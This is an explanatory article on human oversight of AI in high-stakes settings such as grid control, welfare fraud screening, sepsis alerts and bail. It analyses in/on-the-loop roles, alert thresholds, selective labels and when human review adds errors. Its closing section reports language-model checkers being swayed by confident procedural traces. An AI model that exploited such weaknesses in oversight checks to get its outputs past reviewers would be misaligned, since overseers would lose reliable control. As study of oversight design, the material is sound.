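# Human-in-the-loop decisions with AI in high-stakes systems

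## Automated decisions, human decisions and the forms in between

"Human in the loop" usually means that an AI system contributes to a decision and a person must act before that contribution takes effect. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan after software has marked suspicious areas, and a judge who sees a computed risk score before passing sentence. Other systems act alone, with or without somebody watching. Engineers, lawyers and vendors use the same few phrases for all of these, often loosely, although the differences determine which mistakes a person can stop.

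An invented example is the control room of a company that runs a high-voltage grid. A power line heats up as it carries more current, and a line that stays overloaded may disconnect and shift its load onto neighbouring lines. Operators can relieve it by changing the connections inside a substation, so that power takes other routes. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) notes that even a small test network allows a very large number of such switching actions, so a tool that proposes good ones is useful. The tool in this control room issues 1,000 switching recommendations a week, of which 950 are sound and 50 are wrong. A wrong one would, for example, overload another line or leave the grid unable to survive the loss of one more component. An operator approves or rejects each recommendation, and only approved ones are carried out.

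An AI output is anything an AI system contributes to a decision, such as a score, label, ranking, alarm, summary, recommendation or action. An automated decision is one that takes effect without a person judging the case. An operator in the control room who clicks "approve" a thousand times without reading has not judged any of the cases. Those decisions are therefore automated, even though the control room officially makes no automated decisions.

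Suppose the operator objects to 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and to 95 of the 950 sound ones. The 95 mistaken objections are false positives, and the 10 wrong recommendations that the operator lets through are false negatives. The operator has judged 80% of the wrong recommendations and 90% of the sound ones correctly, but only 40 of the 135 objections, about 30%, are justified. This is because the base rate, the share of recommendations that were wrong before anybody checked, is only 5%. For an equally skilled operator, the share of objections that are justified falls as the tool gets more accurate. With a tool that was wrong half the time, the same operator would raise 450 objections, and 400 of them would be justified.

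Reducing one of the two failures also tends to increase the other. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law places people in automated decisions, gives the example of a classifier for skin photographs. If it is adjusted to find more cancers, it will typically mark more harmless lesions as well. The two kinds of error also differ in their consequences. A needless objection in the control room may waste some minutes, while a missed error may lead to the loss of a line. The tool also has its own false negatives, which are overloads it did not foresee and so made no recommendation about. Approving more carefully will not find these, because they are not among the 1,000.

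### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person as in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution, and as on the loop if the process finishes by default but they can prevent, change or override the result. It compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. A rough practical test is to imagine the operator leaving the room. With a gate, recommendations pile up and the grid stays as it was, while with a switch, all 1,000 recommendations take effect, including the 50 wrong ones. An operator who could not have intervened even if present is out of the loop.

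Even after a delay, a supervisor can stop any decision in a batch if the review happens before the decisions are released. Reading the log a week later only lets the supervisor change how the system behaves from then on, so Baum and Laux treat this as a separate, "asynchronous" form of being on the loop. They add an "anticipatory" form, in which people set limits on what a system may do, watch how it behaves and revise the limits.

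A single grid may need several of these arrangements. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) assign millisecond load balancing to the machine alone, within safety limits designed in beforehand, because people are too slow. They put steady operation and predictive maintenance under a supervisor who can take over, and they require human approval before service is restored after a failure. For crises, they describe a "human in command" who sets goals, limits and thresholds for escalation and leaves the AI to work within them. They base this proposal on earlier literature and technical standards, not trials, so it is not evidence of how well people perform in these roles.

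Other writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Crootof and colleagues define it as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, which includes people without whom the decision could still take effect, and they warn that the definition is misleading. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) traces the idea to the engineer Thomas Sheridan's "supervisory control", in which operators intermittently program a computer that closes the control loop by itself. By the causal test, Sheridan's operator would usually be on the loop rather than in it.

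In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) prefer to drop the loop metaphor. They point out that a control loop is a real circuit, in which sensors send information one way and commands return the other way, while being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means only being told. Most decision systems have no return path, and the phrase lets a vendor suggest that a person has control when they only receive information. The objection is stronger for a welfare office than for a power grid, where measurements come in, commands go out and the next measurements show the result. Even for a power grid, the word "loop" doesn't specify what the operator can see or change.

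### Four stages of a decision

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that automation can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can have a different degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The level of automation can differ widely between stages of the same decision. In the invented control room, it is high for acquisition, analysis and selection, because instruments collect the measurements and the tool forecasts which lines will overload and selects one switching action. The process waits for a person only at implementation. A simple protective relay has almost the reverse profile. It does little analysis, comparing a current with a set value, and then disconnects the line without human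 approval. In breast screening, software may scan the mammogram and mark likely abnormalities, but selection stays with the radiologist, who weighs the patient's history and chooses the follow-up.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first AI decision-support tools in use at a transmission operator. The tool proposes ways to prevent congestion within the next 24 hours. It shows control-room operators several plans, with the advantages and disadvantages of each. The software does much of the analysis and narrows the options, but the operator chooses the plan and keeps full control over carrying it out.

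A scale of automation can hide differences in kind, however. On the scale that Parasuraman and colleagues use, a computer that acts only if the human approves is one level below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux object that this small step changes the default from inaction to action. If a grid operator is on the telephone and doesn't respond to a recommendation, the computer changes the grid under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

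### How much the person can change

A point where a person must decide may lead to one possible next step or to several. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models this difference using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source called the oracle, and continue with the answer. When the oracle is a person, the machine models a shared decision.

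Not every question to the person counts in this model. A query is "real" only if the person's answer can send the computation down different paths and at least two different outputs remain possible. The person may also answer with an emergency stop, at which the machine halts with no output, but halting does not count as one of the possible outputs. Three forms follow:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The machine computes the same result whoever is watching, and the person can only let it finish or stop it.
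- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, at the end. The machine prepares some material g(x) from the input x, the person applies a judgement f to it, and the result is f(g(x)).
- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, potentially with no limit fixed in advance. Each answer can change what the machine computes next and what it goes on to ask.

Trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction correspond to a total function, a many-one reduction and a Turing reduction in computability theory. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate them with a driver who uses a route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner returns one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In endpoint action, the planner returns several routes, labelled "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In involved interaction,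 the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", and the planner asks when, with whom and with what luggage. It may then suggest taking a train or travelling on another day.

Asking many questions does not by itself make an interaction involved. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is computationally close to a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ (just over a million) options. Chiodo and colleagues place such a questionnaire just above endpoint action. They concede that the equivalence holds only in theory, since a person can answer 20 questions but cannot read a million options.

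They favour involved interaction, arguing that it lets a person of given ability contribute to more kinds of problem and gives them more chances to notice trouble before the end. This argument concerns what people could contribute, which may differ from what they do in practice. A mathematical oracle answers instantly and never tires, but human oracles can fail in many ways, which the same paper lists.

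By this classification, the invented control-room tool is trivial monitoring, because it computes one switching action that the operator can let through or stop. If it offered several plans, as GridOptions does, it would be endpoint action. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that a later version of GridOptions could let operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's. It would be involved interaction if operators could keep revising and comparing plans for as long as they liked, and the tool based its next proposals on what they entered.

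### Two hard cases

An operator who can only accept or reject is hard to classify using the two accounts. Baum and Laux treat a mandatory sign-off as a gate, however routine, so this operator is in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues associate trivial monitoring with a human on the loop who can only stop the process. The accounts disagree less than they seem to, because Baum and Laux sort arrangements by whether the process can finish without the person, while Chiodo and colleagues sort them by how many results the person can bring about. A process may therefore require an operator who has very little to decide.

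How little control the operator has depends on what a rejection does. In the formal model, the machine halts and produces no output. On a grid, leaving the switches alone while a line heats up has consequences, sometimes worse ones than a mediocre switching plan would have had. If "leave the grid as it is" counts as an output, the operator is choosing between two outcomes and the arrangement becomes endpoint action. The operator's control also depends on what counts as part of the process. An operator who rejects the tool's plan and then works out another by hand has considerable power over the grid, though none over the tool's calculation. The label "trivial" therefore fits the tool better than it fits the control room as a whole. It does identify a real weakness, because an operator who sees how to repair a nearly right plan has no way to tell the tool.

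The other hard case is an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps by calling other software) that asks permission for only some steps. Developers can buy or download this arrangement ready-made. *Human in the Loop*, the documentation for Strands Agents' toolkit for building agents, describes calls to other programs that run immediately if they are allowed or trusted and otherwise wait for a human to approve or cancel them. Temporal, which makes software for running long multi-step processes, documents an agent that pauses only when a proposed action is deemed risky.

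When only some of an agent's actions wait for a person, the agent has a human in the loop for those actions but not as a whole. Baum and Laux reach a similar conclusion about a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing, but has at most an anticipatory role in braking, if the car allows its sensitivity to be set beforehand. The label therefore applies to a type of action, and a claim that an agent "has a human in the loop" is incomplete unless it lists the actions that wait for a person.

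How actions are sorted then determines which errors the operator can stop. Suppose the control-room tool carried out 800 routine recommendations a week by itself and sent 200 to the operator, and 30 of the 50 errors were among the routine ones. Even a flawless operator could stop only 20. If people wrote the list of routine actions and revise it with experience, they exercise anticipatory control. If a model instead rates the risk of each action as it comes up, that rating is itself an automated decision about whether a person learns of the action.

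The system also needs a rule for unanswered requests. In Temporal's example, the request expires and the agent cancels the action, so the action still requires approval. If the action instead proceeded after ten minutes, the approval gate would become a veto window, quite possibly with the same screen and two buttons.

### What the person is there to do

None of these classifications explains why a person is included. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine purposes a person may serve, and observe that policymakers who require a human rarely specify which purpose they mean. Four of these purposes recur in high-stakes systems.

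*Catching errors* is the most familiar reason to involve a person. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these findings wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, since this was not an experiment. The gap is wide, but many findings were wrong even with review. The state later agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

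A person can also *add information* that the system lacks. For example, the estimated risk of an operation may be calculated assuming that blood transfusions are available, but a physician may know that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse one. The program's assumption is then wrong for this patient, even though it holds for patients in general.

*Applying values* is different again, because more data would not settle these decisions. Judges depart from sentencing guidelines when a general rule would be unfair to the defendant before them. If a grid runs short of power and the operator must disconnect a district, the megawatts saved do not determine whether a factory or a care home should lose power.

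Finally, a person may be there to *bear responsibility*. *Society-in-the-Loop* argues that somebody who will suffer the consequences of a mistake has a motive to prevent it. This motive helps only if the person can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns of designs that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

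The remaining purposes on Crootof and colleagues' list include taking over when a system breaks down, giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, slowing a process down and preserving jobs. Several of these have nothing to do with accuracy, and a regulator might accept more errors to achieve them. The European Union's legal tests of human involvement also have more than one requirement.

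An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. An operator who can only accept or reject a plan can catch errors, given some basis for judgement apart from the tool. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a risk score against separate legal reasoning, with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI-generated overlay. Both are in the loop, but the surgeon has much less to check the overlay against. An operator who knows of a repair crew at a substation can use that knowledge only by rejecting the plan, because the tool accepts no corrections. Logging a name ensures that there is somebody to blame, whether or not that person was shown the forecasts. A pool of anonymous reviewers might find more of the 50 errors, but nobody would answer for the ones they missed. Stopping all 50 errors in a week would still not give the residents of a disconnected district a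 reason for the choice.

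## What the AI settles before a person decides

An operator who approves or rejects a switching plan makes the last decision, but software may have made several earlier ones. It may have picked the case out of thousands, applied the threshold at which an alarm sounds, or set the case's place in a queue. It may also have condensed a long file into a paragraph or filled in an answer for the person to confirm. The person still formally makes the decision, but the software may already have settled much of the outcome.

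### Which cases reach a person

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits department of the Dutch tax authorities used a "risk classification model" to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits to review manually. The model compared each application with past correct and incorrect ones, using indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and daycare, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authorities approved low-scoring childcare applications automatically. Officials examined the highest-scoring ones and could label the applicant a fraudster.

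One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. In *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020), the Dutch data protection authority judged this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. The finance ministry confirmed in a letter to parliament that the officials knew neither the score nor the reason for the selection (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

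The ministry stressed in a later letter (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022) that an official, never the model, decided whether anybody was entitled to a benefit. But a new applicant whom the model selected could wait months for the first payment. Amnesty International says selection immediately suspended payments, while the ministry maintains that people already receiving a benefit kept it and waited only for the increase they had requested. The rules were so harsh that a missing signature could cost a family the whole benefit and leave it with tens of thousands of euros to repay. If two families made the same small mistake, the score could determine which of them an official caught. The model was only one cause of the scandal, and Amnesty International also blames strict laws and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud controls.

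An official who doesn't know why a file was selected cannot notice a bad reason, such as citizenship, or limit the review to the doubtful item. There is still a case for hiding the score, since officials cannot simply defer to a score they don't know. The Dutch officials, who did not know the reason, checked the application against the legal requirements, and under such strict rules a broad search was likely to find something. In the ministry's 2021 pilot with 500 rent-benefit applications, officials did know why they had received a file, and they told the applicant.

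### Where the alarm goes off

Many systems involve a person only when a score passes a threshold. Suppose the invented control-room tool gives each of its 1,000 weekly recommendations a score for how doubtful it is. The tool carries out those below a threshold by itself and sends the rest to the operator, who still stops 80% of the wrong ones sent.

| Threshold | Sent to the operator | Wrong ones among them | Stopped | Let through by the operator | Wrong ones carried out unseen | Errors that take effect |
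|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Low | 400 | 45 | 36 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Medium | 200 | 35 | 28 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| High | 50 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 30 | 34 |

The high threshold cuts the operator's load by 95%. If the operator still objects to a tenth of the sound recommendations, needless objections fall from 95 a week to 3. The operator also misses fewer errors, 4 instead of 10. But the number of errors that take effect more than triples, because 30 now bypass the operator. A lighter load might let the operator examine each case more closely. At the low threshold, the operator would have to stop 40 of the 45 errors that reach them, or 89%, to match the original result. At the medium threshold, even stopping every error they see would not be enough, because only 35 reach them.

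Hospitals face this choice with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when it passes a threshold. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. At standard thresholds, the first version caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were right, according to figures cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim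 and colleagues, 2024).

Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the 2021 team said the results differed because Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes and his team had not. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies of the model and found 0.65, close to the 2021 result.

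These figures describe the first version, which more than 100 healthcare organisations still used in August 2025. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. However, catching 60% of sepsis cases required a threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another. With the second site's threshold, the first site would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

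The second version still misses many sepsis cases. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, applied the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. The model missed 399 of 1,049 cases and gave about six false alerts for every true one. Doctors and nurses still see patients whose scores stay low, so a miss, which leaves them without an alert, is less serious than an error that no person sees at all.

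The muting setting also affects which alerts reach staff. Hospitals often silence repeated alerts for several hours, and Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence. When they judged each prediction separately, instead of each hospital stay, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They attribute the drop to early false alarms, which can suppress a later alert that would have come shortly before the sepsis.

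### Who comes first in the queue

A threshold fixes the score that triggers a review, and the number of cases varies. If staff instead work down a ranked list until their time runs out, the time available limits the number of cases, and the lowest score that gets a review varies. The Dutch benefits department worked largely in this way. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores, although the department also claimed to review, in principle, everything above 0.8. The Ministerie van Financiën explained that the number depended on the available staff. An application with the same score and contents could therefore receive a review in one month and pass automatically in another.

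Between 2014 and 2019, officials reviewed about 79,000 people the model had selected. That is roughly 1,100 a month for childcare and rent benefits together, so the figure of 100 cannot describe the whole operation. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those reviewed.

A rank also doesn't show how large a risk is. If nearly every application in a month were correct, there would still be a top 100, and an official who saw only those files might think they were seriously suspicious. Where staff eventually reach the end of the queue, a low rank only delays a case, though a delay can harm a patient with sepsis.

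### Why the record can flatter the system

Suppose the control room uses the high threshold, and the company learns that a recommendation was wrong only when the operator stops it. The company's records then contain 16 errors, and the tool had flagged all of them. From these records, the company would calculate that the tool flags 100% of errors, but it actually flagged 20 of 50, or 40%. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes (the "labels") anyone observes.

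Bail is the standard example. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that when a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed the court date or committed another crime. In child welfare, some outcomes are visible only for families that an agency chose to investigate (*Ground(less) Truth*, 2023). Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least 1983, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when only some patients receive the test that settles a diagnosis and researchers judge accuracy on those patients alone.

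The same gap distorts training. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) observes that a model trained on such records estimates how likely an event is for a person about whom a human had already predicted it, rather than for any given person. Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a simple case in which every applicant the model accepts turns out well. Training on those applicants alone pushes the model to its most extreme permitted setting, because the rejected applicants supply no outcomes to correct it.

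The Dutch department retrained its model partly on files that the model itself had selected. This corrected false alarms to some extent. As examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship accumulated, the citizenship indicator lost weight, and the department dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The model could learn from an incorrect application with a low score only if the application fell into the random sample that officials also reviewed. The labels were also unreliable. The ministry admitted that officials had wrongly reduced benefits when the department failed to record documents properly, and such a file could then count as an example of an incorrect application.

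Random checks expose the hidden errors but add to the operator's work. In the control room, 950 recommendations fall below the high threshold, and 30 of them are wrong. If the operator fully examined a random 95 of the 950, they would find about three errors, which implies roughly 30 in all. The operator's load would rise from 50 cases to 145, and an estimate based on three errors would be rough.

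Sepsis studies have a version of the problem that random checks of the records cannot fix. Both Wong and colleagues in 2026 and Tuttle and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so sepsis that nobody recognised does not count as a miss. An alert may also prompt those orders and so help its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that sepsis rates stayed near their historical level after the new version arrived. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this prompting effect because staff at their hospitals could not see the scores. Their AUC per hospital stay was 0.86, within the range from the four health systems, which suggests that prompting did not greatly inflate the four systems' results.

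### When the AI writes the analysis

An AI that summarizes a case selects which evidence to include. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, give the example of a police supervisor who reads an AI-generated summary of an incident before deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern (a worry that someone vulnerable is at risk). The summary may be accurate but leave out the decisive fact. Rules that require extra care only for "high-stakes" uses can miss such a summary, because the officer who requested it may have regarded it as routine paperwork.

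From such cases they build a broader argument against relying on human review of language models, which produce text in response to written instructions:

1. A narrow tool, such as a face matcher, produces a score or label with a known error rate. The reviewer's job is different from the tool's: to add context and decide what the result means.
2. A language model that summarises or assesses a case produces the analysis that the reviewer would otherwise have written.
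3. To find an error in that analysis, the reviewer must already know the correct one or work it out independently.
4. A reviewer who does this makes the model's work redundant, and one who does not cannot verify it.

They conclude that it is incoherent to promise both the time saved by automating analysis and the safety of human judgement over it. They add that the model's explanation is little help, because it may not reflect what produced the answer. Good writing is not a sign of accuracy either, and they cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

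A reviewer who has the raw evidence can find some errors in an AI summary without redoing the analysis, and checking a claim is often quicker than producing it. Suppose a supervisor handles 20 files a day, and reading one in full takes 30 minutes. If every statement in a summary links to its source, checking the statements might take 6 minutes per file. The supervisor then spends 2 hours a day instead of 10, and can still find invented quotations, wrong dates and misread testimony.

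That reply doesn't work for omissions. If a summary leaves out an earlier emergency call about the same child, no link leads to it, and the supervisor can discover it only by reading the file. Reading two of the 20 files in full would add 48 minutes but find only about a tenth of the omissions. A second supervisor may also receive the summary without the file, and so have no way to check the evidence. When a language model sorts incoming reports, the ones it places last remain available, but people may never open them.

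Relins and Birks are also too quick to call a second analysis redundant. An officer who reads the file first and then compares their conclusions with the model's output saves no time, but may notice something that the officer or the model alone would have missed. Their contrast with narrow tools is less sharp than it appears, since a narrow tool can also leave its user little to check it against, as with Baum and Laux's surgeon. There is still a trade-off, because the time saved depends largely on how much of the evidence the reviewer leaves unread. Relins and Birks recommend pausing operational use in policing until there are evaluations for specific police tasks. Those evaluations would need to measure omissions in particular, since reviewers are least likely to find them.

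### Answers already filled in

A default answer leaves the evidence available, but a person can confirm it with one click and needs a reason and some work to depart from it. Defaults can also be set without AI. Amnesty International reports that Dutch authorities recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking, for parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who had to repay more than €3,000. Those parents lost the right to repay in instalments. The rule existed to speed up thousands of decisions about payment plans.

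An AI system can supply a different default for each case, so its defaults look more like advice than rules. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own studies of such assistance. Formats that gave people a direct answer, instead of supporting their deliberation, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors. This resembles automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice against better evidence. The article is an opinion piece that supports the direction of the effect but gives no effect sizes.

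Before showing the tool's plan, the company could ask control-room operators to record which line worries them and what they would do about it. They could then compare the plan with their own answers, but with 1,000 recommendations a week, even one extra minute on each would add almost 17 hours of work.

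## When a human check removes errors and when it adds them

Even if the control room had time for a full review, the review might add more errors than it removed. In the earlier examples, an objection to a sound recommendation delayed the plan by only a few minutes, because somebody could look again and approve it. But many objections are final, and a final objection to a correct AI output produces a wrong decision. A judge who departs from a risk score detains or releases the defendant, and an operator who cancels a sound switching plan may have no time to restore it before the line disconnects.

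### The arithmetic of one check

Let e be the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate d is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After the check, the errors consist of the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed and the correct ones that the reviewer spoiled:

remaining error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

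Without the check, the error rate would be e. The check therefore lowers the number of errors only if ed is larger than (1 − e)f, which is the same as

d / f > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. In the control room, where 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it is 19. Suppose the operator has a catch rate of 60% and a false override rate of 4%. This operator is 15 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a sound one, which is below the break-even ratio of 19. They correct 30 of the 50 errors but spoil 38 of the 950 sound recommendations, leaving 20 + 38 = 58 errors, 8 more than if nobody had checked. The same operator would reduce errors only if the tool were wrong in more than 1 of every 16 recommendations.

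Counting errors gives a missed overload the same weight as a needless cancellation. If a missed overload does k times as much harm, the check prevents 30k units of harm a week and adds 38, so it reduces total harm when k exceeds about 1.3. With k = 10, weekly harm falls from 500 units to 238, even though the number of errors rises.

Now let the provider improve the tool, while the operator's two rates stay the same:

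| AI error rate | Wrong outputs in 1,000 | Corrected | Sound outputs spoiled | Errors remaining | Check pays if k exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 | 6.6 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.6 | 40 | 40 | 67 |

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations a week, and an operator who reviews them corrects 60% of the errors but spoils about 4% of the sound recommendations. Cutting the AI's error rate from 5% to 1% would remove 40 errors a week without review but only about 14 with it, because the operator would have fewer errors to correct and almost as many sound recommendations to spoil. At the 1% rate, the operator would correct 6 errors and introduce about 40. For the review to break even, the operator could spoil only 6 of the 990 sound recommendations. The operator may also catch less than 60% of the remaining errors,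 because providers tend to fix the obvious ones first and people often catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

Bail decisions provide evidence that human overrides can add errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a judge who preferred to detain more people would not count as less accurate. Outcomes are missing for detained defendants (the selective labels problem), so they estimated them using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. On average, overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden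 it at random.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant facts that it lacked. In a survey, these judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The catch rate and false override rate therefore vary by reviewer, and a ban on overrides would make most of the judges more accurate but the best ones less accurate.

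### Choosing what to check

The e in the break-even condition is the error rate among the outputs that the reviewer sees. A company can raise e without making the AI worse by sending the reviewer only doubtful cases. The earlier threshold example used an operator who objected to 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones. If every objection is final, that operator leaves 105 errors a week when reviewing everything, about 50 with the low threshold, 39 with the medium one and 37 with the high one. This reverses the earlier ranking, which counted only the wrong recommendations that took effect. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a needless override, the low threshold is best.

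The benefit of a human check depends on how well the AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, a property called metacognitive sensitivity. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can lead to better decisions if its metacognitive sensitivity is higher. For example, a second switching tool might make 60 errors a week instead of 50, but mark 100 recommendations as doubtful, with 50 of its errors among them. If the operator who corrects 60% of errors and spoils 4% of sound recommendations reviews only those 100, they will correct 30 errors and spoil 2 sound recommendations. That leaves 32 errors, compared with 58 when the same operator reviews everything from the more accurate tool.

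### Why urging scepticism can backfire

A manager who learns that the operator misses 20 of 50 errors might tell the operator to be more sceptical. Signal detection theory, a theory of decisions based on noisy evidence, explains why this can make matters worse. The operator forms an impression of how suspicious each recommendation looks. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some look fine, and some correct ones look odd. The operator objects whenever the suspicion passes a cutoff, called the criterion.

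Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and sound recommendations give, measured in standard deviations (a unit of typical spread). Its symbol is d′, which is unrelated to the d used for the catch rate. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the formula, which in this setting is

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. For the operator, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(4%) is about −1.75, so the sensitivity is 2.0. The encyclopedia describes two imaginary people with the same sensitivity. One correctly says yes 84% of the time and wrongly says yes 16% of the time. The other's rates are 98% and 50%. The control-room operator could reach either pair of rates just by becoming more suspicious, without getting better at recognising a bad plan.

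| Operator's cutoff | Wrong ones corrected (of 50) | Sound ones spoiled (of 950) | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong evidence needed | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| Original cutoff | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| More sceptical | 42 | 152 | 160 |
| Sceptical of nearly everything | 49 | 475 | 476 |

The first row shows the best result this operator can achieve if both kinds of error are equally bad. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the rule for finding it, assuming bell curves of equal width. The operator should object only when the evidence is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely for a wrong recommendation as for a sound one, or 19 times here. The break-even condition uses the same ratio, but this rule applies it to the weakest case that justifies an objection rather than to all objections on average.

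An operator who wants fewer errors in total should therefore become less sceptical. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless override, the required ratio drops from 19 to 1.9, and an operator using the best cutoff corrects about 38 errors and spoils about 89 sound recommendations. The manager's advice would then be right up to that cutoff, which is hard to find in practice. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research suggesting that people move their cutoff too little in response to an automated aid.

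Better information can help an operator catch more errors without overriding more sound recommendations, because it increases the operator's sensitivity. If a live reading from the substation raised that sensitivity from 2.0 to 3.0 and the operator still overrode 4% of sound recommendations, they would catch about 89% of the errors. This would leave 43 errors, so the check would now help even if missing an error and overriding a sound recommendation were equally harmful.

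*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a real improvement of this kind among reviewers who checked whether debt claims met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against somebody who has not responded to a claim. An AI assistant that cited the relevant passages generally increased the reviewers' precision (the share of their positive judgments that were right), with no evidence of lower recall (the share of actual positives they found). On the debtor's address, for example, reviewers made 48% fewer errors. A stricter cutoff alone would normally raise precision but lower recall.

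Extra text can also change a checker's cutoff for rejecting an answer without adding useful information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with a "procedural trace", a confident written account of the checks that another AI had supposedly made. The models caught almost every planted error with or without a trace, but longer traces made some of them reject more correct recommendations. The most affected model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Even if it caught every error, that model would reduce the number of errors only if the first AI was wrong at least 37% of the time, or about 49% with the longest traces.

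The effect occurred mostly in the three open-weight models, and the two Anthropic models barely changed. Labelling each customer review with the restaurant it described considerably reduced the false rejections, even though the labels added no opinions about the food or prices. The models already caught nearly every error, so the experiment could not show whether long accounts would help or hinder them in catching subtler ones.

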